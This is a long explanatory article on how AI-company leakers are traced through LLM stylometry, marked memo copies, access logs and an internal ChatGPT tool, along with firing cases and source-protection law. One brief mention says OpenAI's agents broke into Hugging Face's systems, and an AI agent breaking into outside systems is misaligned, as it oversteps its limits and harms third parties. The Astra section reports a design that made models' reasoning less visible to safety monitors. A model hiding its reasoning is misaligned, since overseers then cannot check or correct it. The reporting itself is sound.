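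### Details that identify a source

Good technical security doesn't protect a source if the article describes her too precisely. Suppose the engineer is one of 20 people on an evaluation team. If the article cites "a member of the evaluation team", the company has 20 suspects. If it also describes a meeting that six of them attended and a file that five of them could open, the expected number who fit both would be 20 × 6/20 × 5/20, or 1.5, if attendance and access were unrelated. The real overlap would probably be larger, since people who attend important meetings tend to have access to important files, but two details that look harmless separately can still narrow the suspects to a few people.

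To limit the risk of exposing a source, a reporter can say how the source knows the information, which readers most need, and stay vague about who the source is. "A person who saw the results" could be an engineer, a manager or anyone they showed the results to. Using more sources also helps, because a story based on 30 annotation workers exposes each of them less than a story based on one. The reporter may leave out facts about a source but should not invent any, for example by calling a current employee a former one.

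The source and the reporter should agree in advance on how the article will describe the source, because the source has a much better idea of how many colleagues the description fits. They should check it again before publication, when they know what else the article will include. A second article can further narrow the list of possible sources if it makes clear that the same person is talking.

The facts in a story can identify a source even if the description of them doesn't. The foundation tells sources to be careful with anything that only they could know. It also warns that an employee who alone raised a grievance at work may become the obvious suspect when the press reports it. This risk falls on people who complained internally first, as their employer asked. The reporter's best option is to find someone else with the same concern, which would also make a better story.

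Looking for a second source is risky, since that person may mention the reporter's question to a colleague. Publishing without one is also risky because the company may have told a fact to only one suspect to see whether it appeared in print, as The Intercept (2022) pointed out in an article about Elon Musk and leaks.

### Marked copies of a memo

A company can also make each copy of a document slightly different. In 2008 a blog published a letter from a Tesla insider about how little cash the company had. Musk said years later that Tesla had caught the leaker with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. With *n* gaps between sentences, a company can make 2ⁿ different copies. Nine gaps would give 512 versions, enough for Tesla, which then had fewer than 400 employees, and thirteen would give 8,192, enough for everyone at Anthropic.

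Accounts differ on how Tesla found the leaker. According to Ashlee Vance's biography of Elon Musk, Musk retyped the leaked letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of about the same size. Two other publications reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout.

The website Genius used a similar trick on song lyrics, mixing straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red-handed" in Morse code. It later found the same pattern in Google's search results, because copying and pasting had preserved it. Retyping a text in plain characters removes such marks and differences in font.

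Retyping a leaked document doesn't remove changes of wording that can identify the source. Gawker reported in 2009 that Musk had sent each Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. This attempt to find leakers failed when Tesla's top lawyer forwarded his own copy to the whole company, so employees could compare the versions or leak the lawyer's instead of their own.

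A long list of recipients doesn't protect a source if each recipient got a different version of the document. A reporter who has copies from two people can compare them to look for differences. With only one copy, the reporter should consider paraphrasing it, because even a short quotation may include the altered words.

### Identifying people from their writing

Language models have made it easier to identify sources by their writing. The risk is greater for sources who post anonymously or write long messages that a reporter quotes than for those who leak memos, because a memo's wording identifies its author rather than the leaker.

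In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, who had obtained OpenAI's exit agreements, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model 125 words of an unpublished column. The model identified her as the author, she wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, a weaker test because the model could have seen the book in training. The model failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little, but in one case it guessed two other people from the same chat channel, and an employer who trusted a guess like that would accuse an innocent colleague.

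The largest test was published on 1 December 2026 in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues. It used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 was given one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, and named the right person for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The most it could have scored was 84%, because some reviewers weren't on the list.

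The results depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and none of those by people it rated as unknown. Researchers at AI companies often publish in the same field, so the model could probably identify many of them. Someone who has only the model probably couldn't identify a contractor who labels data.

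In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang tested whether an AI agent could identify who wrote 1,000 news articles. When the agent had to list 20 possible authors by itself, it included the right one only 1.2% of the time. With a database of journalists' earlier articles, that rose to 78%. A company's chat and email archives are a database of this kind, and they cover employees who have never published anything.

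Two other studies come closer to a workplace inquiry. Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang's *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) matched anonymous texts to others by the same author among tens of thousands, and did better than earlier methods on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract with just five plausible authors. They counted how many suspects a model needed to reach a given level of confidence, rather than asking for a single answer. A company would probably use the technology similarly, to decide whom to question first.

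Models can also identify people from the facts they mention. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched the web for the people behind 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. For $1 to $4 a profile, it identified 226 (67%) and got 25 wrong. It also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, with two apparent mistakes. In a separate test matching LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, the success rate fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, with about one answer in ten wrong.

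The forum users had openly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they had probably been less careful than a frightened source. None of these tests was a leak inquiry, which would be easier in some ways and harder in others. A team of 20 is a far smaller pool, but its members all write about the same subjects, so subject matter would be less useful for telling them apart. These models rely on it heavily. In a test with 34 recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The leaker may also be an investor or outside evaluator who saw the same results, in which case a model that has to choose from 20 employees would wrongly choose one of them.

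Most of a news article is in the reporter's words, which gives sources considerable protection against being identified from their writing. Reporters can add to it by interviewing sources aloud and quoting a sentence instead of a paragraph. Desai and colleagues found that longer short stories were easier to attribute: Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Having an AI model rewrite the text is only a partial defence. It cut two models' accuracy on a smaller set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell only from 17% to 10%. A reporter who pastes a source's message into ChatGPT to disguise it also gives OpenAI a copy, which is risky if the story is about OpenAI.

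### When protection fails

In 2026 an impostor took control of the Signal username on The Intercept's tips page. The impostor had been asking for tips since at least February, according to *A Third Party Breached The Intercept’s Signal Tip Line*, a Drop Site News report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the impostor's social media account had sought information from, and replied to, lawmakers and federal officials roughly 100 times. On 30 June The Intercept announced a new username and told people not to use the old one. It attributed the change to "security best practices" and didn't mention the impostor, so anyone who had written to the old username that spring would have had little reason to think they were in danger.

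The newsroom was responsible for both the unsafe address and the uninformative warning. Responsibility is harder to assign when a source prints a memo at work and then sends it to a reporter. The source made the mistake, but most people leak once, if ever, while reporters handle leaks for a living. Once the newsroom has the memo, it should find out how the source got it and whether publishing it would expose them. A source who is identified may lose their job, a risk the reporter almost certainly doesn't share. A reporter can promise not to reveal the source's name but can't promise that the employer won't work it out, and should explain this before the source hands anything over.

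The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and works with AIWI, advises insiders to get legal counsel as early as possible, whether or not they plan to be named. A lawyer can read the NDA, explain whether taking the same information to a regulator would be safer, and say which documents the client should leave alone. The Freedom of the Press Foundation tells sources to discuss a leak with almost nobody, but makes an exception for lawyers. Conversations with a lawyer are generally privileged, while a reporter's legal right to resist a subpoena varies. A lawyer can still advise an engineer who has already sent a file to a reporter, but mostly on how to limit the damage.

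## How AI companies restrict information and trace leaks

An AI company can keep a secret out of the news by telling few employees, or by finding and punishing whoever told a reporter. Telling few employees also makes a leaker easier to find, because if 12 people know something that appears in an article, the company starts with 12 suspects.

### Restricting who knows what

Compartmentalisation means limiting each project's details to the staff who need them. A company gives a project a code name, keeps a list of approved people, and gives only those people access to the project's files, code and chat channels. An engineer who isn't on the list may know that a colleague is working on something secret, but not what it is.

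The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, employees had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

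According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fingerprint scanners wouldn't have stopped this, because a rival can collect outputs by using the product as a customer. The changes make more sense as protection against hackers and disloyal employees.

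Anthropic has similar rules for its technical secrets. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company limited how many people knew each of its methods for training models more efficiently. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Yet Amodei sends candid messages about strategy to the whole staff. That difference may partly explain why reporters learn more about executives' quarrels than about training methods.

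OpenAI's internal restrictions on information had large gaps. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, drew on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

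OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights. Keeping the weights out addresses the most serious risk, since a thief who had them could run the model. But an employee could still learn a lot about how OpenAI builds a model without seeing its weights, and a technical reporter would want those details.

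The monorepo's size and complexity may once have protected it, because a person had to know where to look. An AI agent can now search it, which makes broad access riskier. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

Stricter controls slow people down. An engineer who has to request access to a colleague's code may wait a day for what used to take a minute, or rewrite the code from scratch. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some of the employees who had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security got the same impression.

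### The threats behind the restrictions

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times story carried by The Star, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

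OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later, after two people described it to the Times on condition of anonymity. Their disclosure provided one of the best arguments for tighter security at OpenAI, although tighter security discourages such disclosures.

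In October 2026, the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and identify who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

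If the charges are true, file permissions would not have stopped the recorder. But they might have limited what the search tool showed him, since an engineer seldom needs to know which executives are travelling to Riyadh.

Companies can't solve this problem by choosing whom to hire. Under federal and California law, OpenAI can't refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the Times that the company needed the best minds it could find and had to work out how to handle the risks.

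Other companies have accused their own engineers of theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems. Prosecutors said he copied material into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took trade secrets and accepted a job at OpenAI.

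Neither man's case involved a reporter, but the same controls apply to spies and to sources, because both open the same files. Some of OpenAI's internal critics asked for tighter security themselves, including one whom the company later fired over an alleged leak, so this overlap doesn't make the security argument a pretext for silencing critics.

### Tracing an article back to its source

When an article appears, security staff can split it into separate facts and search the company's files, messages and calendars for each one. For every place a fact appears, they get a list of who could see that file, channel or meeting. Many systems also log who opened a file, which is more useful because hundreds of people may have permission to read something that only a few open. The staff then compare the lists.

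Suppose an article reports that an AI company has delayed a model by six weeks, that an executive called the test results "a disaster", and that the company plans to blame a chip shortage. Investigators find that, before the article appeared, 300 people had opened a planning file that mentions the delay and 60 had attended the meeting where the executive made the remark. Eighteen people had done both. Only four of those 18 had read the internal message that describes the plan to blame the chip shortage, so the company has narrowed its suspects from 300 to four without questioning anyone.

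Mistakes in an article can also help investigators trace a leak. If the article says six weeks but the final version of the file says eight, the source may have seen an earlier draft, and investigators can check who opened the file before the change.

Access does not prove that someone was the source, however, and the comparison only works if one person supplied all three facts. If one source described the file and another described the meeting, neither has to be among the 18. The first could be any of the 300 and the second any of the 60, a total of 342 people because 18 are on both lists. The third fact could have come from somebody else. Careful reporters look for a second source, which makes the overlap less reliable for an investigator.

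People also learn things without appearing on any list. Someone at the meeting may have told a colleague, or the finance chief may have told an investor about the delay. The records can also be wrong. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at a company building to make it look like he was at work.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of the four suspects gave the reporter everything. Then each suspect has, on average, a 15% chance of being the source, and a company that fired one at random would have an 85% chance of firing the wrong person.

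Suppose investigators discover that one of the four uses disappearing messages on Signal. The real source would almost certainly use them, but so would perhaps half of the innocent employees on a security-conscious team. The discovery would therefore double the odds that this person is the source, raising the chance from 15% to about 26%. The employee would still be nearly three times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

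A message to the reporter the day before publication would be much stronger evidence. Even that might have an innocent explanation, because the reporter could have contacted all four, and three could have replied only to decline. If the company gave an altered copy to only one person and the altered words appeared in print, that would be stronger evidence still.

A company can usually dismiss an at-will employee for suspected leaking on evidence too weak to persuade a court, unless retaliation law protects the employee.

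### A version of ChatGPT for finding leakers

OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, and it lists the files and channels that contain the published information and who had access to them.

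A language model is well suited to matching news articles with internal documents because articles rarely repeat the documents' wording. A keyword search for "disaster" would miss meeting notes that say the results were "far below target", but a model could recognise that both describe the same thing. The model will also find matches that don't help identify the source, because people at an AI company discuss the same problems in dozens of places, and they discuss the article too once it is published. A search for messages about a cancelled safety test would also return messages from everyone who complained about the cancellation, whether or not they had spoken to a reporter.

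The report cited one person familiar with the matter, and no outlet is known to have confirmed that the tool has caught anyone. The Decoder also didn't know what made this version of ChatGPT special. It noted that OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal AI agent that can search Slack messages and Google Docs, and guessed, plausibly, that this agent could be used to trace leaks.

OpenAI's search tool may deter leaks even if it has never identified a source. Employees who know about it can't be sure how well it works and may decide not to risk being caught, although it evidently didn't deter the person who told The Information about it. Similarly, OpenAI says it never used its power to cancel former employees' equity, but the threat probably still kept some of them quiet.

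The tool can search only what the company can read. If a source calls a reporter from a personal phone, OpenAI's systems will contain the facts that leaked but not the conversation, and investigators would have to ask for the phone to see it.

### The 2024 dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation and said it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on safety and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. He doesn't seem to have given a detailed public account of his dismissal.

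Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer recounts in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or key technical secrets, and had sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident. He said human resources then gave him an official warning.

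The incident just before Aschenbrenner's firing involved a document he had written about safety and security measures and shared with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing drafts like this was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He also said that when he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

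He argued that the date was already public because OpenAI had said it wanted to solve the problem of controlling such systems within four years. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Outsiders could infer a timeline from a public goal of being ready by about 2027, but not that the company was making internal plans around it. Still, it is hard to see how a rival could have used the line.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of giving him another warning. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". A written dismissal notice might settle the dispute, but neither side is known to have published one.

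Aschenbrenner also said that a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing when the board fired Altman. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If the lawyer did ask those questions, the investigation was about more than a document. But Aschenbrenner has given the only public account of that interview, and someone who believes his firing was political would naturally remember the political questions best.

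Even by OpenAI's account, it isn't clear that Aschenbrenner leaked anything to the press. The document he described went to outside researchers, whom safety staff often consult. A company may reasonably forbid such sharing, but calling it a leak suggests he gave the document to the press.

### Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic

Meta has been the most open about punishing leakers. In February 2025 it told The Verge that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and expected to fire more. A spokesperson said leaking was against the rules "no matter the intent". Reporters had recently published a series of stories about staff meetings and unannounced products. Mark Zuckerberg had complained at one of those meetings, in remarks that also leaked, that everything he said leaked.

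Meta did not publicly name the employees or say what they had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether it caught the right people. The 20 made up less than 0.03% of Meta's roughly 74,000 employees. The dismissals may have frightened some of the others, but they didn't stop serious leaks. Six months later, Reuters published its story on Meta's internal rules for chatbots.

Google's best-known cases involved employees who openly disagreed with the company. In early 2021 its security systems locked the account of Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, after detecting that the account had shared thousands of files with outside accounts. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private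 data.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post, under his own name, that a Google chatbot was sentient, and he published his conversations with it. Google therefore did not need access lists to identify him. It put him on leave and then fired him for breaking its rules on employment and data security.

In February 2025, xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker posted his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, so he resigned. He argued that the post revealed nothing secret except his own opinion, because Musk had already discussed Grok 3 in public.

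No similar dismissal at Anthropic seems to have become public. Amodei did not say whether anyone was looking for the person who leaked his memo about OpenAI. So many people received the memo that a list of who had access would have done little to identify the leaker.

These cases probably give a distorted picture of who gets caught, because they come mostly from employees who protested and from one company that wanted its staff to hear about the punishment. Employees who agree to leave quietly, perhaps with severance and a promise not to discuss their departure, never appear in news stories.

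### The inquiry after the Astra article

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model also made less of its thinking visible.

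OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded the next day. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that this position was awkward because Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. Three of the people who started that paper, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had since joined OpenAI's safety staff.

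OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Most public information about the investigation comes from The Wall Street Journal, whose later story appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to a summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), security staff met the researchers in September and asked each to unlock their phone and then show their Signal chats.

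The investigators were interested in conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, a former chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian summary of the same Journal story, Greenblatt had written an article urging AI companies not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in OpenAI's Slack and later sent executives a similar proposal. He shared that proposal with Greenblatt after getting OpenAI's permission and removing confidential information.

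Korbak knew Greenblatt through another project. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR brought in Greenblatt to speed up the analysis of the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him over Signal. So at least some of the contact that later looked suspicious was part of Korbak's job.

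OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, and the Journal reported the firings the same day. Riley's *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that they had gone "outside established company procedures". The Journal's first version did not name them, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that the newspaper soon added their names, citing anonymous sources. The three say they did not tell the press about their dismissal, which suggests that someone else leaked the outcome of the investigation.

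Korbak later wrote that the company's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of The Information's article and said they did not know who was. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan reported that the company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

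NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had supplied an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, who wrote that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns. The research leader also wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning visible and continuing to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI could give the memo to a reporter because a company can waive its own confidentiality whenever that helps its case.

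### What is agreed and what is disputed

Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni had extensive contact with outside safety researchers, or that Wang opened an executive's email not meant for her. The two sides also partly agree about Astra. The researchers' letter mentions Korbak's work on the cause of "the drop in CoT [chain-of-thought] monitorability in Astra-class models". So the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, as The Information reported, although Pachocki disputed how reporters had described the change.

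According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI suspects that the researchers gave Greenblatt sensitive information and that he passed it to The Information. Greenblatt says he received no sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni and gave none to the publication. Two days after the article appeared, he wrote on X that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". The post shows he was worried about the model, but an outsider could have noticed this ability by testing it.

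The three argue that they had no reason to leak the design because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits. Pachocki's own comment supports them, because if publicity could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor, people trying to prevent that race would have been foolish to leak the design. But a frustrated researcher might have thought that public pressure would work better than private negotiation, so their argument is evidence against a leak but doesn't rule one out.

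Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

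Wang's case seems to have little to do with the Astra article. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. The executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own, and she says she told the executive within minutes of clicking on a sensitive one by accident. If that is all that happened, firing her was very harsh, and the company's IT department was partly to blame. OpenAI could have other evidence about her but hasn't made any public.

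Both sides could be telling the truth about the main accusation. Korbak and Balesni might have broken a rule about how to send information to outsiders but had nothing to do with the article. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information, not of talking to a reporter. The researchers could also have followed the rules as everyone understood them in August and lost their jobs because the company became stricter in September. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Aschenbrenner had made much the same defence two years earlier.

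OpenAI could clear up part of this without revealing a secret by publishing the policy it says the researchers violated and the date it took effect. They have a harder time proving their innocence. Disappearing messages protect a source from an employer, but they also leave an innocent employee with no record to show.

OpenAI fired the researchers 12 days before the Justice Department announced the arrest of the engineer accused of planting a recorder, so public alarm about the arrest can't have influenced the decision. Free Press Journal, however, wrote that the dismissals followed the arrest.

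Nobody has publicly identified who told The Information about Astra's design, or shown that it was only one person. The three also mentioned a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a board-level memo, and said the company never asked them about it. It is unclear what the memo was or whether anybody shared it.

The reporters who wrote the Astra article presumably know whether the three are telling the truth about it. But clearing an innocent person would shorten OpenAI's list of suspects, so the reporters have good reason to say nothing.

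## What the law protects when an insider talks

In a California court, the reporters who wrote about OpenAI's Astra model could probably refuse to name their source. If OpenAI found a source, that person would have almost no legal protection for talking to the reporters. American law protects people who publish leaked information much better than people who supply it, so a reporter's confidence about the law is little reason for an insider to feel safe.

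### When someone demands a source's name

Reporter's privilege is a legal right to refuse to identify a source, and its strength varies. California's version, a shield law in the state constitution, bars courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to reveal a source or hand over unpublished material. Courts normally use contempt, which can mean fines or jail, to force a reluctant witness to answer.

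The closest precedent for an AI leak is the California Court of Appeal's *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). In November 2004, two websites, PowerPage and Apple Insider, published details of an unannounced Apple music-recording device code-named Asteroid. One drawing looked identical to an image in Apple slides marked "Need-to-Know Confidential". Apple sued the unknown leakers and got permission to subpoena the websites and the company that hosted PowerPage's email. The host's owner had told Apple that many messages in the account contained the word "Asteroid", though the court noted that these presumably included a demand from Apple's lawyer that PowerPage remove the articles.

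The trial judge had sided with Apple, writing that "an interested public is not the same as the public interest". The appeal judges disagreed. They held that the shield law covered the websites' publishers and that, on the evidence so far, a separate constitutional privilege also protected the sources' identities. They also held that the federal Stored Communications Act barred Apple from using a civil subpoena to get the messages from the email host.

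The constitutional privilege is conditional. According to LexPlug's summary of *O'Grady v. Superior Court*, a company must exhaust other ways of finding the source before it can compel a reporter to name them. An AI company with detailed access logs and a version of ChatGPT that searches employees' messages could exhaust those options much faster than Apple could in 2004, and then tell a judge that it had no one left to ask but the reporter.

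The shield law has gaps too. If a company sues the news outlet itself, a judge can impose penalties other than contempt on the outlet for withholding evidence. A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can sometimes outweigh the shield. Federal judges don't have to apply California's shield law to federal claims, so a company might prefer to sue under federal trade-secret law. Federal courts in California recognise a weaker privilege for reporters.

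The US Supreme Court has been less protective than California. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), it held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges. Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter, had watched two people make hashish and promised not to identify them. Lewis Powell, one of the five justices in the majority, added that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Many lower courts have relied on his opinion to recognize a qualified privilege, mostly in civil cases. Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The House of Representatives approved one in January 2024, but it stalled in the Senate.

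A reporter who got a leak from inside OpenAI has a good chance of resisting the company's demand to name the source, but a much worse chance of resisting a federal prosecutor's. Prosecutors would have little interest in who described a shortened safety test, but they might well want to know who disclosed the design of a model that the government considers important to national security.

### Publishing the material, and keeping the promise

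A reporter can usually publish something that a source had no right to take. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone illegally intercepted a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators in Pennsylvania, and a radio host later played the tape on air. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the host because he had played no part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast a conversation about a matter of public concern.

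Reuters could publish Meta's chatbot rules on much the same reasoning. But a reporter who asks or helps an employee to break into a colleague's account can't rely on this case. The justices also expressly left open whether the result would be the same for trade secrets. An AI company would have a stronger argument against an outlet that published the full method for training a model than against one that reported a dangerous test result.

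*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) is the main case about reporters who break promises to sources. Dan Cohen, who was working for a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to name him. Editors at two newspapers overruled the reporters and printed his name, and his employer fired him the same day. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a claim over the broken promise, and Cohen eventually won $200,000.

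An engineer could use this precedent if an outlet published her name after agreeing not to. She would need evidence of a clear promise, such as a written message. She would have no such claim if the reporter kept the promise and her employer identified her from its access logs.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A company can sue an employee who discloses one despite a duty to keep it secret. Criminal charges are harder to bring, because federal prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A source who only wanted to warn the public has a reasonable defence to such a charge.

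Much of what insiders leak isn't a trade secret, though an NDA may still cover it. For example, Dario Amodei's opinion of Sam Altman wouldn't help a rival company build anything.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

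The immunity lets an engineer give her lawyer an internal document that she thinks is evidence of a crime. It doesn't cover sending the same document to a reporter, or disclosing a danger that breaks no law.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Companies may not enforce, or threaten to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

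Whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024, according to AIWI. The Washington Post reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. Those rewards are 10% to 30% of what the agency collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators.

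That denial may not answer the complaint, because a contract can violate the SEC's rule even if the company never enforces it. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. No penalty against OpenAI is known to have followed the complaint.

Other protections under securities law depend on whom an employee tells. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns insiders about the Supreme Court's 2018 *Digital Realty* ruling, which limited the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation rules to people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who tells only her manager doesn't qualify.

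The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, and OpenAI's staff generally don't have it yet. The act could cover a researcher who believes her company is lying to investors about its safety tests.

In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections do not cover leaks to the media. Boeing had fired two of its auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls.

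### California's SB 53

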